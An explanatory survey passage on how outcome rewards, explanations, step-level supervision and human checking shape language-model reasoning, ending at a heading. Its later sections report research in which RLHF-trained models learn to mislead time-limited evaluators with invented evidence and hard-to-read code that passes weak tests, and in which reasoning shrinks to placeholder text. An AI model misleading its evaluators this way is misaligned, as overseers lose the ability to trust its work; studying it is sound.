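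The variety of the simulators also mattered, as the variety of causal graphs had in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. Astorga and colleagues trained two more copies of the model on randomly generated systems in which every variable followed the same type of simple logical rule. On counterfactual questions from GSM8K and the three published networks, these copies averaged 11.2% and 12.0%, compared with 10.8% for the untrained model and 18.2% for the model trained on GPT-5's simulators.

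Astorga and colleagues do not claim that the trained model has learned to represent causal mechanisms internally. It might still rely on templates or regularities in the wording. They suggest testing it on new kinds of graphs and mechanisms while keeping the wording the same, and editing its internal activations, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT.

Every CauSim question includes the rules of the system, so even a perfect score would show only that a language model can derive answers from a causal model it is given, not that it could discover those rules by experiment. Interactive games with unexplained rules test that ability more directly.

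## Training on explanations and on reasoning steps

Astorga and colleagues' simulators checked only a model's final answers. A teacher can give more detailed feedback by explaining why an answer is right or by marking each step of the working.

In the 1980s, Tom Mitchell, Gerald DeJong and other researchers built programs that could learn a general rule from one example by explaining it. This method, explanation-based learning, starts with a set of rules about how the world works, called a domain theory. Suppose a program is given a cup that is red and light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an open top. Its domain theory says that a cup is something people can lift, stand on a table and drink from, and that people can lift light things with handles. The program uses such rules to prove that the object is a cup, then keeps only the features that the proof needed. It drops the colour, although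 nothing in the example shows that colour is irrelevant. Because the explanation comes entirely from rules the program already has, the program cannot discover a cause that its domain theory leaves out, and if the theory is wrong, it learns a wrong rule.

### Predicting why an answer is right

Neural networks usually start without a domain theory, so someone else has to supply the explanations. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave explanations to agents that learn from rewards. Each agent moved around a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be green and the others purple, while every other feature came in matching pairs. The agent had to compare all four objects, because an object that seemed unique among three could match the fourth.

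During training, a program that had access to the rule generated two kinds of explanation. When the agent faced an object, the program described it, for instance as a large, striped, purple pentagon. After the agent chose, the program identified the feature that made the choice right or wrong, such as "Correct, it is uniquely green". The agent had an extra output that learned to predict these explanations. The researchers didn't specify how the agent should use them and gave it none during testing.

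Agents trained this way chose correctly more than 90% of the time in both two-dimensional and three-dimensional worlds. Agents trained on rewards alone stayed near chance in three dimensions. In two dimensions they learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but mostly failed when the odd one out differed in shape or texture.

Explanations also affected what agents learned from ambiguous rewards. When the correct object in training was unique in several features, agents trained without explanations later chose mostly by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. In another task, agents had to experiment with a magic wand, as in the later imitation study, and only those trained with explanations succeeded.

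Giving agents the explanations as an extra input did not help. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input. But an agent that has to predict "uniquely green" is penalised until its activations contain that information, and the part of the network that chooses objects can then use it. Agents that received the explanations and had to predict them did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy each sentence from input to output without working out why the object was unique.

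Extra information alone does not account for the benefit of explanations. All the agents in the two-dimensional world also learned to reconstruct the whole image in front of them, which contains far more detail than a sentence, but those without explanations still failed. The explanations also had to relate to what the agent was doing. Sentences that were true of something in the room but unrelated to the agent's actions slowed learning in the basic task and prevented it in the wand task. Sentences chosen without regard to the room did not help.

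According to Lampinen and colleagues, psychologists have found that people can learn a general pattern from a single explained example. People also generalise better after explaining something to themselves, even if nobody tells them whether the explanation is right. Adults are choosier than children about explanations and prefer ones that name causes likely to matter in other situations. The agents, by contrast, needed hundreds of millions of steps and many repetitions of similar sentences, partly because they were learning the language at the same time.

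The agents had no such standard and relied on whichever feature the explanations mentioned. Training on explanations can therefore pass on causal knowledge that rewards do not contain, but also the explainer's mistakes, as a faulty answer key can.

### Marking each step

In the standard version of process supervision, people label each step of a language model's solutions as correct or incorrect. A second model, called a process reward model, learns to predict these labels through supervised learning. It can then estimate the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply these probabilities.

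Suppose two solutions simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One divides both numbers by 16, and the reward model gives its two steps probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, which multiplied together give the solution a score of 0.95. The other crosses out the sixes, and its steps get 0.05 and 0.90, for a score of 0.045. Developers can use the step scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as rewards that make credit assignment easier in reinforcement learning.

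In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school-level word problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed fewer labels. But models needed step feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well. A year later, Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 step labels. They had reward models choose among many solutions to each problem. The process reward model, which was trained on the step labels, chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

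Labels on that scale are expensive, so many developers now estimate them. In the Monte Carlo method, a language model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as good if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. But a bad step can still lead to a right answer. After a solution has crossed out the sixes and written 1/4, nearly every continuation will end with 1/4, so the method, which still relies on final answers to label steps, will label the mistake as good.

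### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a step checker without step labels in the training data. Their method, TIPS, gives a language model a problem and someone else's solution. The model writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution's answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes everything in a rewarded response more likely, including the step labels. Training should therefore reinforce careful checking of the steps if it leads to better predictions about the answer.

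They trained two small models, each with 4 billion parameters, on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. They then tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. One model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and the other's from 60.3 to 85.2. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4, without any special training for the task, scored 79.4. OpenAI's older o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9.

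Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the model's thoughts must reveal about the steps. Let Z be the thoughts, Y the true step labels, D the true verdict on the answer and R what the model represents before it starts thinking. If the model's predictions are wrong with probability P_e, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

Here I is the information, in bits, that the thoughts provide about the step labels, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose that before thinking, the model gives the answer a 50% chance of being right, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If its final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, H(P_e) is 0.47. If the step labels almost determine whether the answer is right, the last term might be 0.1. The thoughts must then provide at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

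This guarantee is limited because a model could satisfy the bound without checking any steps. It could solve the problem itself, see that its answer differs from the one in the solution, and conclude that at least one step must be wrong. The ProcessBench results are better evidence that the models learned to check steps, because the test requires models to locate the first error.

The training worked less well when the verdict depended less directly on the steps. In a test on tool-using agents, average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. An agent may fail because it stopped searching too early, without any single step being clearly wrong. On mathematics, one older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at predicting whether answers were right, while its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think the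 model learned a shortcut. Training raised a model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it could write out its thoughts, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels without them.

Better step checking did little to help the models choose between solutions. When the stronger of the two picked the best of eight solutions to each problem, it chose correctly 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. The maximum possible was 78.1%, because some problems had no correct solution among the eight.

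### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

Step labels are most useful if the model relies on its written steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether RLVR encourages this. They measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether somebody else could reach the answer from that reasoning.

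Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) comes from interrupting the model. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its original final answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose two models each write four steps, and for simplicity we cut the reasoning only at the end of each step. The table shows how likely each model is to give its final answer at that point:

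| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

For model A, the divergence from the final 90% is 0.53 after each of the first two steps, 0.15 after the third and 0 after the last. The average is 0.30. Model B's answer was settled by the end of the first step, so the rest of its reasoning made no difference.

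To measure sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and have a second language model work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the reasoning about 16/64 is "Find the largest common factor and divide by it". The second model needs the question to get 1/4, so SR is 0. If the reasoning is "The top of the fraction is 16, and 16 divided by 16 is 1; the bottom is 64, and 64 divided by 16 is 4", the model can get 1/4 without the question, so SR is 1. If six out of ten pieces of reasoning score 1, the average SR is 0.6.

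### What outcome rewards did to the reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters separately on each of 40 tasks, such as rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and finding shortest paths. Causal importance fell in 19 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short barely changed the answers in those tasks.

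In many of these tasks, the model seems not to have needed written reasoning. The researchers trained copies of it to answer directly. In tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies did about as well as the models that wrote out their reasoning, averaging five percentage points higher. In the other tasks, writing out the reasoning raised scores by 18 points. When reasoning does not help a model earn rewards, the reward does nothing to keep it meaningful. In the most extreme case, another model's entire reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

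Yu and colleagues report that causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across the 40 tasks, larger improvements in accuracy went with larger improvements in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57), but the correlation with causal importance was only 0.17, which could easily be chance. The 50-point threshold is not sharp, since both measures also rose on difficult competition mathematics, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This result fits Wen and colleagues' argument that RLVR encourages correct reasoning when correct reasoning is what leads to right answers.

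The models were small and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so the 19-in-40 figure may not apply to today's largest systems, which often write much longer reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose during training, but causal importance still ended near zero in some tasks.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. One was to show the model some good examples before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks in which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out step-by-step reasoning. They then trained the small model to imitate this reasoning, but not the final answers. The approximate averages after reinforcement learning were:

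| Examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with larger sets. This may be partly because outcome rewards tend to preserve a model's initial style of reasoning. Across the 40 tasks, models that began with clear reasoning were the most likely to end with it.

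The other method needs no examples. It adds the SR or CIR score of each response to its reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. A model could earn the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version of SR that deletes any restatement of the question, and that score also rose. The CIR reward has a similar weakness, which they did not test. It rewards a model for being unable to answer early, so a model could in principle earn it by learning to answer badly whenever its reasoning is cut short.

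### Reasoning can cause an answer and still be wrong

The "causal" in "causal importance" refers to the reasoning's effect on the model's answer, not to whether the reasoning correctly describes causes in the world. Suppose a model reasons about the hospital as follows: "58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 72% of untreated patients. The drug therefore lowers the chance of recovery, so the hospital should stop using it." If the model could not have reached its conclusion without comparing the two rates, its CIR is high. A reader can follow the argument without seeing the question, so its SR is 1. But the drug helps patients in both groups, so following the advice would lead to avoidable deaths.

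An explanation can be sufficient even if its arithmetic is wrong. For example, "The fraction is 16/64, and crossing out both sixes leaves 1 over 4" is a sufficient explanation of the answer 1/4. High scores on both measures therefore make a model's reasoning more useful for finding its mistakes, without making mistakes less likely. To reward correct causal reasoning, a training signal has to be based on comparing the model's claims about causes with evidence about those causes.

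### Rewarding correct beliefs about causes

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, propose such a signal. They want to prevent what they call reward entrenchment, in which a model reaches right answers from a wrong causal model and each reward makes it more committed to that causal model. Their training objective, ERM, has three parts:

loss = task loss + λ × epistemic regret + μ × inconsistency

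The task loss is ordinary outcome feedback, and the last term penalises faults in the model's causal graph, such as loops. Epistemic regret is the difference between the outcomes the model predicts for an intervention and the actual outcomes, measured as a KL divergence. For example, if the model expects 58% of patients to recover when everyone gets the drug, and a trial shows that 70% do, its epistemic regret is about 0.03. This regret stays above zero even if the model answers every question in its training set correctly.

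Chang and Geng support the proposal with what they call a separation theorem. It concerns two observed variables, X and Y, that share a hidden cause but don't affect each other. One of their examples is a robot that drops items more often at red shelves. The real cause is a conveyor belt that shakes the floor, and most shelves near the belt happen to be red. Suppose half of the shelves are near the belt, and 80% of those are red, compared with 20% of the others. If the robot drops 30% of items near the belt and 5% elsewhere, it will drop 25% of items at red shelves and 10% at the rest. The theorem states that a reward that depends only on X and Y, here the colour and the drops, cannot rule out that red shelves cause drops. Under some further assumptions, a learner that also records the results of interventions will eventually reject this idea.

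The theorem assumes that the outcome-only learner just observes the colours. If the robot could repaint shelves at random, it would drop 17.5% of items at shelves of either colour, and it would learn from ordinary rewards for not dropping things that the colour makes no difference. The program that assigned the hospital's drug learned from its rewards in the same way. So the theorem distinguishes learning by observing from learning by acting, as the causal hierarchy theorem already does. It does not show that outcome rewards are inadequate for a learner that sets X itself.

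Chang and Geng's simulation has the same limitation. Over 500 episodes, the outcome-only learner became 99% confident in an effect that did not exist, while the learner with epistemic feedback reduced its confidence to 1% within about 50 episodes. Their total regrets were 349 and 9, respectively. But the second learner had a record of interventions, which is enough to find the right answer, according to the theorem.

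### Correcting language models with causal criticism

In their experiments with language models, Chang and Geng did not train on this objective but tested whether criticism of a model's causal reasoning leads it to correct a wrong answer. They took 1,360 scenarios from a benchmark designed so that the answer suggested by correlation is wrong. They used the answer key to select each model's wrong answers, then either asked the model "Are you sure?" or criticised its reasoning, for example by naming a confounder it had overlooked.

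| Model | Wrong answers (approx.) | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after causal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 170 | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 105 | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 205 | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 235 | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 100% | 83.3% |

Only the first two models improved by a large and statistically reliable amount. The result for GPT-5.2 is based on about 50 cases, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made only 12 mistakes, so its apparent decline amounts to two answers.

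The researchers' choice of cases also makes the correction rates hard to interpret. Every answer in the test was wrong, and the paper's examples are yes-or-no questions, so a model could get a perfect score by reversing its answer whenever somebody objects. The criticism was also based on the benchmark's explanation of the right answer and included a cue that the model had been wrong.

Outside such a test, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Chang and Geng report that the criticism led GPT-5.2 to abandon 8% of its correct answers. If they had criticised every answer and these rates had held, the model would have corrected 2.9% of all its answers and made 7.7% wrong, lowering its accuracy from 96.3% to about 91.5%. GPT-4 Turbo abandoned only 0.5% of its correct answers, so by the same calculation its accuracy would have risen from 87.5% to about 98%.

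But GPT-4 Turbo's results varied considerably across experiments. In a second experiment, with 782 cases, it corrected 5.2% of its mistakes after "Are you sure?" and 58.7% after causal criticism. In a third, with 170 cases, it corrected 52.9% and 64.1%, so the advantage of causal criticism was only 11 percentage points, compared with 59 in the main experiment.

The second experiment also tested criticism of the same length and style but without causal terms. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 52.8% of its mistakes after this non-causal criticism, only 5.9 points fewer than after causal criticism. GPT-5.2 corrected slightly more after the non-causal version (74.5% against 69.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from receiving detailed criticism, whether or not it uses causal terms.

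In a separate test, a judge wrote the criticism after seeing only the scenario and the model's reasoning, with no answer key or hint that the model was wrong. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its mistakes when this criticism used causal terms and 34.5% when it did not. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer in about 300 such tests. This is the most encouraging result for the method because the test comes closest to how people would have to use the method.

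The tone of the criticism affected some models' accuracy. In 1,000 scenarios, GPT-3.5 gave 16 fewer correct answers with an authoritative critic than with a polite one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 7 fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 6 more and Llama 3.3 gave 2 more, while GPT-4o's total did not change. Chang and Geng suggest sending a question to a different model or to a person if criticism makes the first model's answers worse.

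Chang and Geng also treat wrong answers as evidence that a model has confused correlation with causation, which is not always justified. GPT-5.4-nano correctly answered 52.4% of 500 yes-or-no questions from CLadder, half of which had the answer yes. Chang and Geng count the other 47.6% as cases of this confusion, but a model that guessed at random would get nearly the same score.

### Judges that trust a right answer

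Language models often supply the step labels or criticism in these methods, so the results depend on how well those models recognise bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this with solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and either removed a fact from the problem that the solution needed, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

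All nine reasoning models in the study could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, detected 83.4%. Most models detected circular arguments, but all did poorly when a step was missing.

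In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution states that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits, and cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, and in its explanation credited it with an equation that was not there.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people in the United States on school-level problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed the flaws in 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, so they were almost as good at grading as at solving. The comparison with models somewhat favours people, because the models' problems included harder competition mathematics, on which the models graded worse. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step.

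The models' written reasoning suggests that they often miss flaws because they solve the problem themselves, find that the answers match, and then overlook or excuse the faulty steps. To test whether the right answer causes the lenient grade, Sun and colleagues edited the activations of four open models. For flawed solutions that a model had accepted, they replaced the model's internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. This changed the verdict in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. A judge that assessed only the reasoning would have rejected these solutions both before and after the edit.

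Sun and colleagues suspect that outcome training produces this bias, because it rewards models for reaching right answers and not for checking arguments. They did not compare models with different training, so this remains a hypothesis. Process reward models failed in similar ways, although their training is meant to teach them to judge steps. Monte Carlo estimation of step labels might explain some of this, since it also labels bad steps as good when they lead to right answers. TIPS does not directly discourage the bias either. If a solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, a model is rewarded for predicting that the answer is right, whether or not it identifies the error in that step.

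The bias also affects research on outcome training. Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K relies on a language model to judge the reasoning behind right answers, the case in which Sun and colleagues found judges least reliable.

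## How human checking changes what a system can do

Human checking can improve results in two ways. Someone can check a system's answers at the time of use and pass on only those that seem right, which changes what the person and the system achieve together without changing the system. Developers can also change the system itself by training it on people's verdicts.

### Drawing many answers and accepting one

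Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of giving at least one right answer, but someone still has to pick a right answer out from the wrong ones.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and the checker accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 45 times in 140, or 32% of the time. In general, if a share p of answers is right, and the checker accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones,

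P(right | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. After 50 attempts the checker has almost certainly accepted something, but the first answer it accepted still has a 68% chance of being wrong. Reducing b from 10% to 1% helps far more, because accepted answers are then right 83% of the time. The stricter checker accepts only about one answer in 18, compared with one in seven, so the system needs more attempts to get an answer accepted.

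*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies this reasoning to unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and to language models used as judges. Both sometimes accept wrong solutions, and adding computation does not help tell these apart from correct ones.

When questions vary in difficulty, extra attempts can even make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on half of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. It keeps trying until the first checker accepts an answer or it runs out of attempts:

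| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 7% | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | 30% | 65% |
| 50 | 49% | 51% | under 1% | 49% |

Easy questions soon get an accepted answer, which is usually right. Most of the answers accepted later are wrong answers to hard questions, where the model would have done better to give no answer.

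A checker's error rates also depend on which model's answers it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the model changes.

Adding checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three checkers each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, a majority accepts only 2.8%. But suppose one wrong answer in eight contains a mistake that each checker overlooks 80% of the time, and the checkers reject all other wrong answers. A single checker still accepts 10% of wrong answers, but a majority of three accepts 11.2%, and a majority of a very large panel accepts nearly 12.5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns of this effect among language models with shared blind spots.

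AI reviewers of scientific papers seem to have similar blind spots. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. The study recommends adding them to a human panel rather than replacing it.

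### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a formal language for mathematics with a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Barring bugs, the checker never accepts an invalid proof, so b = 0 and the formula gives 100% however rarely the model succeeds. This means 50 attempts can raise a 5% chance of success to 92%.

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by its Astra model to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz, the Lean versions contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. Readers need that number to judge how often Astra succeeds, but not to judge whether the ten proofs are valid. With an ordinary checker, which sometimes accepts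 invalid proofs, they would need it for both, because a company that tried thousands of problems would collect many invalid proofs that passed.

When a proof has no formal version, readers have to rely on human experts, who can overlook a gap. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

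Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant to prove. If someone accidentally defined "graph" to include only graphs without edges, a theorem about all graphs might become trivial, and Lean would accept the proof. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for the ten results from August, and that the company took responsibility for their correctness.

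Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that the startup Axiom has published some of its work in peer-reviewed journals and pairs each Lean proof with one that people can read. The journals' reviewers can then concentrate on whether a result is interesting.

A formal proof cannot establish what causes what in the world. Lean could verify that 70% of the hospital's patients would recover if everyone took the drug, given the recorded rates and the assumption that severity is the only confounder, but it could not verify that assumption.

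### Learning from human preferences

Most of what people ask of language models has no formal proof or answer key. Developers therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts which one they will prefer. A standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

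If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, for example, A's score should be about one point higher than B's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

Human feedback can teach a model things that are hard to put into rules, such as what makes a summary clear. It can also pass on causal knowledge. If doctors consistently reject advice to withhold the hospital's drug, the model learns to stop giving that advice. But if most evaluators find the comparison of 58% with 72% convincing, the model learns to make it more often.

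*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward: the true reward that developers want, such as whether an answer is correct; the verdict of people with limited time; and the output of the reward model, which imitates those verdicts, including their mistakes. Training directly raises only the reward model's output, so a language model can earn more reward by making wrong answers look right.

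### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models.

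The other language model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded each program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

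They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could run the programs on their own tests and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output was produced before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
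|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. With the first reward model, evaluators became less accurate than a coin toss. Training on people's verdicts therefore also makes checking at the time of use less effective. Suppose half of a model's programs are wrong and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones. If they approve 29.6% of the wrong ones, an approved program is right 73% of the time. If they approve 47.9% of the wrong ones, that falls to 63%.

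The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes per question both times, and their average time on programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds. But the model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs had become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set. For the same problem, the program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

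As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness, using the answer key and the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and wrong outputs were much less misleading than after ordinary RLHF, so the flawed reward seems to be the main cause of the misleading outputs. On the questions, wrong answers misled evaluators less partly because the model wasn't rewarded for arguing well. Its explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

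The study's estimate of the effect's size is now mainly of historical interest, since the models were small and the evaluators had little time. But the incentive it identified is present whenever developers reward approval and evaluators can be fooled.

### Possible remedies

The control experiment suggests the simplest remedy, which is to reward correctness wherever a program can check it. RLVR does this for mathematics and code, but a program's checks may be incomplete. The two easiest tests were also an automatic check, and training with them as the reward produced programs that misled people.

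When only people can judge an answer, another model can help them by splitting the task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising the answer or arguing against it in a debate. The evidence on debate is mixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 study in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They point out that researchers had rarely tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that RLHF makes more common.

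Letting a language model judge on its own removes the limit set by human time, but Sun and colleagues found that such judges often accept flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer. Looking inside the model also failed in this case. A probe had detected almost perfectly when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed code, with an AUC of 99.3%, but a similar probe was hardly better than chance at detecting wrong programs from the RLHF model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

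### Code that passes its tests

In software development, an automatic check can differ widely from an expert's judgement. Programmers submit changes to a project as pull requests, and a maintainer, who is responsible for the project, accepts them or sends them back.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the programmers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The average across all 15 was 42 minutes, about half the time the original programmers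 had needed to write the changes from scratch. These estimates are rough and exclude the time spent finding the problems.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released in 2024 and 2025. All the tasks came from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

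Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, which tests rarely measure, but others broke different parts of the project or did not solve the original problem. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions.

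The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get to revise their work after a review. The maintainers' comments might have helped the models do better, so METR does not claim that the models were unable to meet the maintainers' standards. Newer models may need less help.

### Research judged by the original authors

Research is even harder to check automatically, because part of the work is deciding what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

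They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but had abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents had already received similar criticism from AI reviewers. Their own reviewing program, which was given only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts but listed them among many minor ones. The agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and rarely reconsidered their methods. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

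Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case their judgements could serve as a training reward. But both AI-written papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

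### More code than people can review

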